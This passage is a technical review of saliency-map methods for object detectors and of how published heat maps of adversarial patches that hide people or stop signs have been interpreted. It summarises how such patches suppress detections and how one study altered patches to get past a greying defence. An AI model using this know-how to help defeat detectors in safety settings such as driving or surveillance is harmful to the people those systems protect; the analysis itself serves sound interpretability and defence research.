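Draelos and Carin (2020) turned the cell-by-cell product into a method called HiResCAM in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. HiResCAM skips step 3, multiplies each activation by its own gradient, and then adds up the channels.

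HiResCAM is provably exact for a classifier that ends in a single fully connected layer, when the analyst uses the last convolutional layer. The raw score is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight, so the HiResCAM values are the terms the network adds up to get the score. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee, because it averages weights that the network applies separately.

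The guarantee fails if more layers follow. Suppose a later layer computes max(0, 2 − *b*), where *b* is the patch's activation, and its output supports "person". When *b* = 3, the output is 0 and stays at 0 if *b* changes slightly. The gradient is therefore zero and HiResCAM leaves the patch blank, even though setting *b* to 0 would raise the output to 2. Draelos and Carin state that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to highlight only relevant locations in such networks. For classifiers with the CAM ending, which include ResNets and DenseNets, the two methods agree at the last layer.

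To measure the difference, they modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that each ended in one fully connected layer without the averaging step. On 1,449 photographs, the mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations the model used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. For people it was 0.95 in one network and 1.08 in the other. HiResCAM's distance was zero in every class, which follows from the proof because the HiResCAM map and the locations the model used are the same calculation. The experiment therefore measures how much the two methods differ but does not independently support HiResCAM.

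Their test with human judges may matter more to people who read heat maps. Workers compared the two maps for 250 image-class pairs without knowing which method had made each map. For the class "person", they judged the Grad-CAM map more focused on the person in 65% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 22%. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped the true outlines of objects slightly better on average. Grad-CAM's explanations were less accurate but looked better because averaging tends to spread the heat over more of the object. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of these methods, also warns against confusing a map's faithfulness with its ability to locate objects.

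### A network that could not use part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the averaging error on a network with a known blind area. They removed the last pooling step from VGG-16, which left a 14 × 14 grid of activations. In the first fully connected layer, they set the weights for the grid's bottom nine rows to zero and kept them at zero throughout training. Because convolutions overlap, some pixels in the area those rows cover could still affect the rows above, but the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not influence the output.

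The masked network was still a reasonable classifier. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask.

They then made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. For one set they joined pieces of two photographs, and for the other they used an image generator. They scored each map by taking the square root of the sum of squared values in the blind strip and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map, which gives 0 for a correct map.

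| Method | Joined photographs (× 100) | Generated images (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A completely flat map would score 49, because the strip is 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49, so these figures are not percentages of the heat. Grad-CAM did much better than a flat map but still coloured an animal that had no effect on the prediction, while Eigen-CAM did no better than a flat map. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients, so avoiding gradients isn't enough to prevent this. Like Grad-CAM, they give each channel a single weight for the whole grid.

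A theorem in the same paper covers a small untrained network with one convolutional layer and one linear layer. The lower half of the linear weights is zero, and all other weights are random. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including the half the network doesn't use, and its lower bound rises with pixel brightness. This is partly because the random channel weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the signed total averages zero. Step 5 then sets negative totals to zero, which leaves a positive average. The theorem doesn't extend to trained networks, which is why the experiment was needed. It is still a reason to be careful when reading Grad-CAM maps of patches, because a bold pattern can activate many channels whether or not the later layers use them.

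HiResCAM made a different error in the same test. Its maps were always blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% couldn't affect the network's score. Pixels in the remaining 37% could affect it by changing activations higher up the feature grid, but HiResCAM assigns that influence to the cells where it arrives. Its guarantee covers the cells of the last feature grid, not the pixels that fed them. A distant patch could be missed in the same way if convolutions carry its effect into the person's cells before the mapped layer.

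### Treating cells as players in a game

Cai derives both methods from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each cell of the feature grid is a player, and the score is the payoff. A cell's Shapley value is the change in the score when that cell is added, averaged over every order in which the cells could be added.

Computing this exactly would require evaluating the score for a huge number of subsets, so Cai first approximates the score with a linear function. Each cell then changes the score by the same amount regardless of the order in which cells are added. That amount is the HiResCAM value, the sum over channels of the cell's activations times their gradients. Grad-CAM replaces the gradients with their channel averages, so its result no longer equals the Shapley value unless the gradients within each channel are equal. Cai suggests that averaging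 may help because gradients can be noisy, while the feature maps preserve the layout of the image.

In this account, a negative value is a real contribution against the class. Cai therefore suggests that the map before step 5 is the proper explanation, though he keeps that step for highlighting what supports a class. He objects more strongly to methods such as LayerCAM, which discard negative gradients before adding up the channels. In his example, these methods highlighted a cat and a dog even in a map for "yellow lady's slipper", the class with the lowest predicted probability. With such a method, an analyst can't recover a patch's negative contribution from the total before step 5, because the method has already discarded it.

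Cai's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds a correction for the curvature of the score. The gain on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images was small. With ResNet-50, a combined measure of map quality rose from 78.64 for Grad-CAM to 78.77, while random channel weights scored 48.77. He computed these maps at the layer where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree, so we can conclude little about averaging from this result. The correction also doesn't help when a patch has pushed a unit into a flat region. In the max(0, 2 − *b*) example, the slope and curvature are both zero at *b* = 3, so ShapleyCAM would also leave the patch blank.

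## Producing a map for one box

A map for a hidden person has to show what influenced that person's candidate box rather than the "person" class in general, and Grad-CAM is poorly suited to this.

Saha and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a photograph of three boats. They computed Grad-CAM for YOLOv2's detection of the right-most boat, and the map highlighted all three. This happens because Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the box's score into one weight for each channel, which discards the gradient's information about where the box is, and a channel that responds to boats is active on every boat.

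A Grad-CAM map for one box could easily mislead in a patch experiment. Suppose two people stand side by side and only one holds a patch, which hides its holder from the detector. The map for the hidden person can highlight both people, and the analyst can't tell whether the highlighting on the hidden person comes from that person's own box or from channels that respond to people anywhere in the image.

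### Keeping the position of each gradient

Saha and colleagues' remedy, DetGrad-CAM, leaves out the averaging. Its map is the HiResCAM product with negative totals set to zero:

map(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ*ₖ* ∂*y*/∂A*ₖ*(*i*, *j*) × A*ₖ*(*i*, *j*))

The choice of layer matters more for DetGrad-CAM than for Grad-CAM. In YOLOv2's last feature layer, only one cell has a non-zero gradient for a given box, so DetGrad-CAM could colour only that cell. At an earlier layer, the gradient spreads over the area that feeds into the cell, and the map becomes informative. Saha and colleagues support the method with a few example pictures and no measurements.

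Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, added one step and tested the result more thoroughly. Their method also gives every position in every channel its own weight, but it first blurs the gradients:

*w**ₖ* = Φ(∂*y*/∂A*ₖ*)

map = max(0, Σ*ₖ* *w**ₖ* ∘ A*ₖ*)

Here Φ is a Gaussian blur and ∘ means multiplication cell by cell. Zhao and Chan blur the gradients because individual ones are noisy, and they set the blur's width according to the size of the predicted object. The score *y* can be the class score or any of the four box coordinates, so one box can have five maps. In their examples, the class map was strongest near the middle of the object, while the coordinate maps followed its extent.

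Grad-CAM also put more heat on the wrong objects than ODAM did. Of the heat that fell inside objects' boxes in COCO images, the share in the boxes of objects other than the one being explained was 77.0% for Grad-CAM and 34.8% for ODAM.

The blur can bring back a little of the averaging error. In the invented 2 × 2 grid of the previous section, the patch had an activation of 3 and a gradient of −1, and the next cell had a gradient of 3. If the blur mixed those two gradients equally, the patch's weight would become (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 and its value would change from −3 to 3. This error is most likely with a small patch on a large person, because a large object gets a wide blur. It's worth also computing the map without the blur, and keeping the negative values, since DetGrad-CAM and ODAM otherwise leave a suppressing patch blank.

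*G-CAME* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) keeps Grad-CAM's single weight per channel and multiplies the result by a Gaussian mask centred on the object. The mask confines the map to one object, so a patch far from the box will be missing from the map even if it caused the whole error. The published formula also subtracts the channels with negative weights, which makes their contributions positive, so a channel that lowers the score is coloured as if it supported the box.

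### D-RISE, step by step

D-RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs no gradients, only many runs of the detector on partly hidden images. The steps are:

1. Describe the target as a box with an objectness of 1, a score of 1 for its class and 0 for all other classes.
2. Make a random mask. Each cell of a 16 × 16 grid is visible with probability 0.5 and hidden otherwise. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the image size and crop it at a random offset, so that the cell edges fall in different places each time.
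3. Multiply the image by the mask, which blackens the hidden parts, and run the detector.
4. Compare every resulting candidate box with the target, using the match score introduced earlier (overlap × class similarity × objectness).
5. Keep the highest match as the weight of that mask.
6. Repeat for about 5,000 masks, multiply each mask by its weight and add them all up.

A pixel gets a high value if the detector tended to find the target when that pixel was visible. Petsiuk and colleagues multiply the three parts of the match so that a low value in any one makes the match low.

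The class similarity in step 4 is a cosine, which compares the proportions of two sets of scores and ignores their size. Suppose a patch cuts a box's person score from 0.90 to 0.10 and its dog score from 0.09 to 0.01. The cosine with the target is 0.995 before and after. If the patch also lowers objectness, the objectness term reflects that drop, but Petsiuk and colleagues leave the term out for detectors that don't produce an objectness score. For those detectors, an analyst should replace the cosine with the class score itself, because otherwise the map may not show the suppression at all.

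When a detector has only one class, the cosine is always 1. Zhao and Chan tested D-RISE on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowd scenes where "person" is the only class. The hottest point of the map fell inside the right person's box in 1.5% of cases, compared with 95.5% for ODAM. They attribute D-RISE's poor result to class scores carrying little information when there are few classes. This is a serious limitation because many patch experiments use person detectors.

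### Why a suppressing patch looks cold

Suppose a patch hides a person by lowering objectness. The numbers are invented. The best candidate box overlaps the target by 0.8 and has a class similarity of 0.9, whether or not the patch is visible. Only objectness changes:

| | Overlap | Class similarity | Objectness | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch visible | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.144 |
| Patch masked | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.648 |

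Masks that hide the patch get 4.5 times the weight of masks that show it. The final map is a weighted sum of the visible parts of the masks, so the patch's pixels receive only the low weights.

If half the masks hide the patch, a patch pixel has an average value of 0.5 × 0.144 = 0.072. A pixel with no influence is also visible in half the masks, regardless of whether the patch is hidden. The average weight of those masks is (0.144 + 0.648) / 2 = 0.396, so the pixel's value is 0.5 × 0.396 = 0.198. The patch therefore appears in the map as a cold region, with lower values than the irrelevant background.

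Petsiuk and colleagues colour their maps from blue for the least important regions to red for the most important. On that scale the patch would be the bluest region, and a reader would think it mattered least. Subtracting the neutral value of 0.198 from every pixel in the map fixes this. Irrelevant regions move to zero, regions that support the detection become positive, and the patch becomes −0.126.

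A real map is likely to show a weaker contrast than this example because a random mask seldom hides the whole patch. In a 416 × 416 image, each mask cell is 26 pixels wide, so a patch 100 pixels across spans about four cells in each direction. The chance that one mask hides all 16 cells is 0.5¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000, and D-RISE uses only 5,000 masks. The patch will look cold only if covering part of it is enough to weaken it. The masks also hide about half of the person, which lowers objectness independently of the patch. Coarser masks would hide the whole patch more often but make the map blurrier.

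A different problem is that step 5 can keep a bystander's box instead of the hidden person's. With the patch visible, the hidden person's best match scores 0.144. A bystander whose box overlaps the hidden person's by only 0.2 scores 0.162 if the class similarity and objectness are both 0.9. For masks where the bystander wins, the map reflects the wrong person. An analyst can check for this by recording which candidate won for each mask.

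Petsiuk and colleagues suggest how to read maps of missed objects. In one of their images the detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. They infer that the detector still treats the straps as evidence for a backpack and that the failure probably came later, for instance in duplicate removal. They suggest that if a map highlights nothing relevant, the detector never learned the necessary features. With a patch, another possible explanation is that the detector recognises the person's features but the patch counteracts them. A warm person next to a cold patch would fit that explanation, but a warm person alone would also fit a failure in duplicate removal.

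### Scoring regions together

D-RISE gives each pixel one value, averaged over whatever else was visible, so it hides effects that depend on a combination of regions. Suppose either half of the patch is enough to suppress the person's detection. Masking either half alone leaves the match at 0.144, but masking both raises it to 0.648. Covering one region at a time would therefore suggest that neither half matters. The effect of covering the person's torso can also depend on the patch. It may be small while the patch is suppressing the box and large once the patch is gone.

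Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, designed VX-CODE to capture such joint effects. The method divides the image into square tiles and either adds or removes them. Insertion starts with an empty image and adds the tiles that most raise the match with the target box. Deletion starts with the full image and removes the tiles whose absence most lowers the match. Each choice accounts for the tiles already added or removed, so a tile that is useful only alongside others can still rank highly.

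The search can also choose tiles in combinations of two or three. In one example, choosing single tiles missed the rim and handle of a mug, while choosing pairs found them early. The insertion and deletion searches can give different results. For a surfboard, the insertion search picked out the board and the sea around it, while deletion picked out only the board.

The published version can miss suppression because its match leaves out objectness. In the example above, the match would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 whether the patch was visible or hidden. Yamauchi and colleagues note that the search works with any score, so an analyst can put objectness back. The match would then rise as the insertion search added the person's tiles. The search would add the patch's tiles last, because they lower the match, so the patch would again be cold in the finished map.

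A more direct search would remove the tiles whose absence *raises* the match most, which neither of the published directions does. The search would also need to try removing tiles in pairs, because with the two-halves patch no single removal helps.

VX-CODE can miss a distant patch because it restricts its search when the target box covers no more than 20% of the image. It then considers only tiles whose centres lie inside the box or within a seventh of the image's width and height from it. Yamauchi and colleagues assume that regions farther away contribute little, but this assumption fails when a distant patch affects the detection. To find such a patch, an analyst would have to remove the restriction, which would make the search longer.

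### Detectors built on transformers

DETR and its successors make each prediction from one of a set of "object queries", not from a grid cell. Each query gathers information from the image through cross-attention, a layer that assigns every image location a weight for that query.

Gradient methods still run on such a detector. Zhao and Chan applied ODAM to DETR using the last stage of its convolutional network. But several transformer layers follow that stage, and the gradient describes their combined effect only for small changes in the stage's output.

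*EIVE* (2026) builds its maps from cross-attention instead. It finds the query in the last decoder layer that is most relevant to the target object, follows that query through selected layers and builds a map from its attention. This needs only a forward pass, and its scores on COCO and two other datasets were comparable to or better than those of existing methods. The drawback for a suppressing patch is that attention weights are never negative, so they show where a query gathered information but not whether that information raised or lowered the score. DETR's encoder also mixes information between locations before the decoder reads it, so the cells over the person may already carry the patch's influence.

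Masking methods avoid these complications because they use only the detector's inputs and outputs. Yamauchi and colleagues applied VX-CODE to Grounding DINO, a transformer detector that finds objects described in words, and VX-CODE scored better than Visual Precision Search, a similar method from 2025. *PhaseWin* (2026) reduces the number of model runs this kind of search needs. In its detection test on COCO, PhaseWin needed about 2,160 runs per image, compared with 10,100 for an ordinary greedy search, and scored slightly better.

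### Cost, access and published scores

The methods differ enormously in speed:

| Method | What it needs | Reported time | How a suppressing patch tends to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetGrad-CAM | Activations and gradients | Not reported | Blank |
| ODAM | Activations and gradients | About 2 ms per box | Blank, or hot if the blur changes its sign |
| G-CAME | Activations and gradients | 0.435 s per box | Possibly hot near the box, missing far from it |
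| D-RISE | Images in, scored boxes out | About 70 s per image for YOLOv3, 170 s for Faster R-CNN | Colder than the background |
| VX-CODE, tiles in pairs | Images in, scored boxes out | 96 to 768 s per box | Cold if the match includes objectness |

These times come from different graphics cards and detectors, but the gap was just as wide when researchers timed two methods in the same study. Zhao and Chan needed about three minutes per image for D-RISE, and Nguyen and colleagues needed 252 seconds. D-RISE makes up some of this time in crowded images because it uses one set of masked images for every target box. VX-CODE reaches its lower figure by trying only the 30 most promising tiles in pairs and returning to single tiles after the first tenth.

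To compare faithfulness, most of these studies use insertion and deletion scores. For deletion, the tester removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and records how quickly the detection weakens. A low area under that curve is good. For insertion, the tester adds the pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a high area is good. Yamauchi and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 COCO detections per detector. (SSGrad-CAM++ is an earlier gradient method that keeps position.)

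| Method | DETR, insertion | DETR, deletion | Faster R-CNN, insertion | Faster R-CNN, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.535 | 0.311 | 0.648 | 0.293 |
| ODAM | 0.659 | 0.150 | 0.854 | 0.148 |
| D-RISE | 0.839 | 0.149 | 0.867 | 0.152 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 0.871 | 0.114 | 0.900 | 0.126 |
| VX-CODE, single tiles | 0.904 | 0.053 | 0.912 | 0.072 |

Grad-CAM is clearly the worst, which agrees with the boat example. VX-CODE's lead is less convincing than it looks, because the method chooses tiles to raise or lower the match as fast as possible, which is also what the test measures. VX-CODE also had a separate map for each test, because Yamauchi and colleagues used the insertion search for the insertion score and the deletion search for the deletion score.

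Studies also disagree on whether ODAM or D-RISE performs better. On the one-stage detector FCOS, Zhao and Chan found that ODAM scored higher on insertion (50.33 to 43.35) and nearly the same on deletion. Part of the disagreement may arise because they measured the detector's confidence, which is what ODAM explains, while Yamauchi and colleagues measured the match that D-RISE uses.

All of these results describe objects that the detector found, and Yamauchi and colleagues kept only detections with a class score above 0.7. A suppressed box starts with a much lower score. Over 600 pedestrian detections in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026), D-RISE had a mean deletion score of 0.112 and EigenCAM, which ignores class, had 0.350. But the deletion scores also rose with the detector's confidence. For EigenCAM, the rank correlation was 0.74 overall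 and as high as 0.92 among the low-confidence detections, so a good (low) deletion score may partly reflect a weak detection.

With a suppressing patch, the deletion test can give a better score to a map that wrongly ranks the patch last than to one that correctly ranks it as the most important region. If the patch is ranked first, the tester removes it first and the match jumps from 0.144 to 0.648. This increases the area under the curve, which counts as a bad result.

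## Reading the maps of patches placed on the object

When a person holds a patch against the body to hide from a detector, the published heat maps tend to show a bright patch. Researchers have interpreted that brightness in nearly opposite ways, which we can call the distraction and resemblance readings. In the distraction reading, the patch draws the model's attention away from the person, who then goes undetected. In the resemblance reading, the model responds to the patch as if it were a person, and the detector fails because there is too much evidence of "person" in one place. A bright patch is consistent with both readings, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

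### Attention drawn away from the person

Tan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DOEPatch*, make a detailed case for distraction. They designed T-shirt patches to fool several detectors at once, by lowering a quantity they call the "energy" of the person class:

energy = average over images of Σ*ⱼ* max(*fⱼ*, 0.4)

Here *fⱼ* is the confidence of the *j*-th "person" candidate. Pushing a candidate below 0.4 does not improve the objective, because the maximum stays at 0.4. The detectors report boxes that score above 0.5, so a patch can succeed while the person's candidate still scores just under 0.4 and the detector still has considerable evidence of a person.

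Tan and colleagues draw some of their evidence from the attacked detectors. With a patch in the test images, the detectors produced far fewer "person" candidates and more candidates for some other classes. In their examples, YOLOv2 reported a teddy bear, YOLOv3 an apple and Faster R-CNN a potted plant. Tan and colleagues infer that the patch lowers the energy of "person" by raising the energy of other classes.

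The fall in person candidates is weak support for any mechanism, since the patch was optimised to produce it. The rise in other classes is more interesting, but whether it could cause the fall depends on the detector. YOLOv2 makes the class scores of a box sum to one, so a higher "teddy bear" score has to lower the others. YOLOv3 scores each class separately, so a higher "apple" score need not affect "person". The counts also don't show whether the person's own candidate changed its label or whether it lost confidence while new boxes formed on the patch.

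The heat maps are Grad-CAM maps of the same images with and without a patch. Tan and colleagues describe two patterns. In one, the patch disturbs the heat on the person, and the detector detects no one. In the other, the patch attracts all the heat and the detector gives it a wrong label.

They also measured how much the maps changed by computing the share of the area within each person's true box where the two maps differed, averaged over 288 test images. This share was 60.92% for the YY patch (made using YOLOv2 and YOLOv3), 68.27% for YF (YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN built on the VGG16 network) and 64.96% for YYF (all three detectors). They conclude that the patches severely disturbed the person's features and so caused the detector's errors.

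Tan and colleagues computed all of these maps with a VGG16 classifier trained on ImageNet, not with an attacked detector, so the maps show how a different network responded to the same pictures. The classifier has no objectness score or candidate boxes, and ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes don't include a general "person" class. Tan and colleagues also don't state which class score they explained.

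If the disturbance in the maps explained the missed people, we would expect the patch that disturbs the maps most to hide people best. Their published figures allow a rough check. The last three columns give the average precision each detector lost, in percentage points:

| Patch | Heat-map area changed (%) | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN with VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YY | 60.92 | 67.49 | 57.80 | 30.13 |
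| YF | 68.27 | 21.04 | 41.91 | 43.94 |
| YYF | 64.96 | 52.78 | 41.65 | 44.81 |

The YY patch changed the maps least, yet it was the most effective of the three patches against both versions of YOLO. It was also the most effective against YOLOv4 and a Faster R-CNN built on ResNet-50, neither of which was used to make any of the patches. It was the weakest only against the detector built on VGG16. Three patches are far too few to establish a correlation, but this is roughly the pattern to expect if the maps reflect VGG16's features and not whatever hides people from YOLO.

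Heat maps for a harmless control patch would have helped. Tan and colleagues tested a random-noise patch and a plain blue one, but only for their effect on detection, where YOLOv2 lost 3.83 and 3.74 points. They don't report how much either patch changed the heat map. Any opaque square on the chest replaces part of the picture inside the person's box, so it will change the map there somewhat. A figure of 61% would mean very little if the blue patch had changed 55% of the area, but it would be impressive if the blue patch had changed 10%.

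A single harmless patch may not be enough as a control. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried three on YOLOv5 with COCO images. Mean average precision was 60.10% with random noise, 58.89% with grey and 53.75% with white. The choice of control changed the result by more than six points, and it could plausibly affect a heat map as well.

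Adding a patch can make a person fade in a Grad-CAM picture even when the raw values on the person stay the same, because the colours are usually scaled to each map's maximum. Suppose the raw value on a person's torso is 2 with and without the patch, and the patch's value is 8. Scaled to a maximum of 1, the torso falls from 1.0 to 0.25 and changes from red to blue. The word "attention" makes this easy to misread, because it suggests a fixed supply, so that whatever the patch gains the person must lose. Grad-CAM has no such supply. Tan and colleagues don't specify whether they compared raw or scaled maps, so some of the changed area could come from the scaling.

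### A traffic cone that switches the patch on

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, have a cleaner comparison, because their patch is present in both pictures. They put it on a stop sign and optimised it so that the detector would find the sign normally until a second object, the trigger, appeared nearby and made the sign lose its objectness. In the physical test, the trigger was a traffic cone.

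The attack became less effective as the distance between the cone and the sign increased. Within 5 cm, it hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 90.4% of cases and from YOLOv5 in 95.5%. At 15 to 20 cm the rates were 44.1% and 51.5%, and beyond 30 cm the cone's influence was negligible. Jiang and colleagues suggest this was because they had varied the trigger's position too little during optimisation and because each part of a convolutional network draws on a limited area of the image.

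Their saliency maps cover three situations:

- Without the cone, the sign is the brightest region and the detector finds it.
- With the cone, the cone is the brightest region, the sign is dark and the detector misses it.
- In a failed attack, the cone is present but the detector still finds the sign. Both are fairly bright, though the sign is dimmer than it was without the cone.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the attack works by shifting the model's attention from the sign to the cone. The failed attack is the most useful of the three cases because it shows that a bright cone on the map isn't enough to hide the sign. It also fits a gradual shift in attention that sometimes doesn't go far enough.

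The darkness over the sign could also be a result of the missed detection rather than its cause. The paper doesn't name the saliency method or the score behind the maps. If the maps were computed from the boxes the detector reported, a missed sign would have no box and would go dark whatever had hidden it. In the failed attack the sign still had a box, so it would stay bright. A map of the sign's own candidate box, computed in all three situations, would show which explanation is right.

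The cone's brightness also needs a comparison, but Jiang and colleagues show no map of the cone next to an unpatched sign. A new object beside a sign may appear bright on the map in any scene. If the cone is just as bright next to an unpatched sign, its brightness has little to do with the attack.

### Patches that look like the class they hide

The resemblance reading starts from the person maps of Liang and colleagues, who had expected patches to count against "person". Instead, most of the hottest points in the maps were on the patches, both in digital images and in photographs of printed patches. A patch they made to hide dogs was also hot for "dog".

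They conjecture that the patch may introduce phantom people in front of the real one. A "person in person" would go against what the detector learned from its training images, so it would miss the real person. They doubt that anyone could give a complete theory of the effect.

They also used the hot patches to build a defence, which computes the map, colours the hottest 15% of pixels mid-grey and runs the detector again. They tried it on 50 images in which a patch had hidden the person from YOLO, and the detector then found the person in 46 of them. On 50 images without a patch, greying the hottest pixels lost no detections. The percentage mattered. In one example, the person stayed hidden when they greyed less than 10% of the pixels and was lost again above 30%, presumably because too little of the person was left.

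The test shows that the heat usually overlapped the region responsible for the miss. It doesn't particularly support the resemblance explanation, because greying works whenever the map highlights the patch, whatever the reason. Greying the hot pixels brought the missing box back, so they must have been lowering the final score, even if they were raising the person score that the map explained. The colours can therefore be badly misleading, since someone who took red to mean "helps the detector find a person" would expect greying to make detection worse.

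A later experiment in the same paper bears more directly on the conjecture, although Liang and colleagues ran it to see whether an attacker could get past the defence. They altered the patches to reduce their heat for "person" while keeping them effective. At each step they changed a pixel only if doing so would also lower objectness, or if the heat's gradient at that pixel was at least three times the objectness gradient. They stopped once the patch's total heat had fallen by about 70%. Of the 50 altered patches, 28 still hid the person despite the greying defence.

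If these patches worked because they looked like a person, removing most of the apparent likeness should have weakened them, but more than half evidently didn't weaken enough to matter. This suggests that the heat is often a side effect, though the result isn't decisive, since about 30% of the heat remained and the procedure was designed to protect the attack.

Their other defence is relevant to the distraction reading. It runs the detector on a small region of the image and enlarges the region step by step. If a person is detected and then lost as the region grows, it raises an alarm. It caught 95 of 100 patched images, half of them with the altered patches, and raised no false alarms on 100 clean ones. The uncovered parts of the person were enough for a detection until the region included enough of the patch. So covering the person doesn't explain the miss, and something in the patch overrides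 evidence that is still visible. Distraction is one possible explanation, but a patch that simply lowers objectness would give the same result.

### Testing the "person in person" idea

Everyday photographs often show one person in front of another, as in crowds or when parents carry children, so a detector trained on them has many examples of this in its training data. For the conjecture to hold, the phantom would have to be unusual in some other way.

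There are at least two other explanations for a patch that is hot for "person". One is that the patch really does contain person-like features, but they play no part in hiding the person, which different features do. The attack lowered objectness and placed no penalty on the person score, so nothing in the optimisation would have removed the person-like features. As in the earlier example with invented scores, a box can disappear while its person score stays high.

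Liang and colleagues attribute the heat to the lowering of objectness, because the two gradients they compared were opposed on 50.3% of patch pixels. On those pixels, a step that lowers objectness raises the heat. On the rest, the same step lowers the heat, and counting directions doesn't show which effect is larger. The sizes and directions of the gradients, recorded throughout the optimisation, would be better evidence.

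The class score seems to matter more for some detectors than for others. Zhu and colleagues built one patch by lowering the product of an objectness term and a class term, and another without the class term. Removing the class term made almost no difference on YOLOv5, where mean average precision was 23.61% with it and 23.32% without it. On Faster R-CNN, removing it weakened the patch, and precision rose from 29.27% to 34.23%. These are single figures covering all classes, but they suggest that lowering objectness was enough against YOLOv5. If so, a map of the person score would explain little about why YOLOv5 failed to detect a person.

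The remaining explanation is that the map is wrong. Liang and colleagues used ordinary Grad-CAM, whose averaging can highlight a region that lowers the score, as the 2 by 2 example showed. Patches are good candidates for this error because they pack a lot of detail into a small area. Liang and colleagues' own region-growing defence relies on that detail, since it looks for the patch by moving towards the most complex parts of the image. The maps in *DOEPatch* are also suggestive, because an ImageNet classifier with no general "person" class highlighted some of the patches, so a patch doesn't have to resemble a person to be highlighted.

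The patch that hides dogs doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because all of them allow it to be hot for "dog". A "dog" map of a patch that hides people would be more informative. If that patch is also hot for "dog", the heat probably reflects strong activations in general. Liang and colleagues report no such map.

The explanations do make different predictions for other tests that they didn't run:

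| Explanation | Person score when a plain square replaces the patch | An ordinary photo of a person in place of the patch | Signed map without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phantom person confuses the detector | Falls | May hide the holder | Patch positive |
| The patch lowers objectness, and its person-like features are incidental | Falls | Doesn't hide the holder | Patch positive |
| Averaging has put false heat on the patch | Stays the same or rises | Doesn't hide the holder | Patch near zero or negative |

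The photograph test is the easiest to run, and it is the only one in the table that distinguishes a confusing phantom from harmless resemblance. If a photo of a person hides its holder more often than a noise patch of the same size does, that would be considerable support for the conjecture. If it doesn't, a defender of the conjecture could still reply that the patch resembles a person in some way that an ordinary photo doesn't. The signed map has to come from a layer before the last one, for the reasons given for DetGrad-CAM.

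### Comparing the layers

One saliency map per image compresses the whole network into a single picture. Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, in *DetectorDetective*, built an interactive tool in 2022 that shows what happens in between. It takes a photograph and an attacked copy and displays the two side by side at successive stages of Faster R-CNN:

- feature maps at five scales, from P2 (the finest) to P6 (the coarsest)
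- the first-stage network's objectness maps, and its maps of the adjustments to each box
- the final boxes and labels
- Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps for the image as a whole

The aim is to find the stage at which the two images begin to differ. In one example, the attack moved the box around a train. The P2 feature maps looked similar in both images, but the box-adjustment map at P6 was tilted in the attacked one. Vellaichamy and colleagues conclude that this attack affected part of the first-stage network. In another example, the detector reported several objects in the empty sky around a kite. The difference was already visible at P2, where features had scattered over the sky, and it continued into the objectness and Grad-CAM maps.

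The third example, in which the detector labelled a bear as a dog, shows how flexible such readings can be. Vellaichamy and colleagues first say that the saliency maps emphasise the lower half of the face in both images and play down the bear's eyes in the attacked one. A few sentences later they say that the same maps play down the lower half of the face, which agrees with what they had found in the P2 maps. When two pictures differ slightly all over, a reader can easily find a difference that suits the explanation.

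These attacks made faint changes across the whole image instead of using a patch, and they produced invented, shifted or mislabelled boxes, not hidden objects. But the method suits on-object patches well, because it can separate failures that a single map would not distinguish. If the feature maps over the person's head and legs, away from the patch, look normal at every scale but the objectness over the person has collapsed, then the person's features survived and the failure lies in how the first-stage network scored them. If the features there have already changed, the patch's influence spread through the convolutions before any box received a score. If objectness over the person is normal, the fault is in the second stage.

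A comparison of clean and patched images would also need a third column showing a harmless patch in the same place. Reporting numbers, such as the average change in the cells over the head, would help too, since the bear example shows how loosely people can interpret maps by eye.

### What would change in newer detectors

The maps described above all come from older networks: a VGG16 classifier, versions of YOLO up to YOLOv5, and Faster R-CNN. Zhu and colleagues also used YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD in their 2026 attack, and they present no saliency maps. We should be careful about applying either reading to current detectors, because some of the arguments depend on components they lack.

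YOLO26 has no objectness score that a patch could lower while the person score stays high. If a patch hid someone from YOLO26 and the map still highlighted the patch for "person", incidental resemblance to a person would be a much less plausible explanation, and an analyst should suspect the map first.

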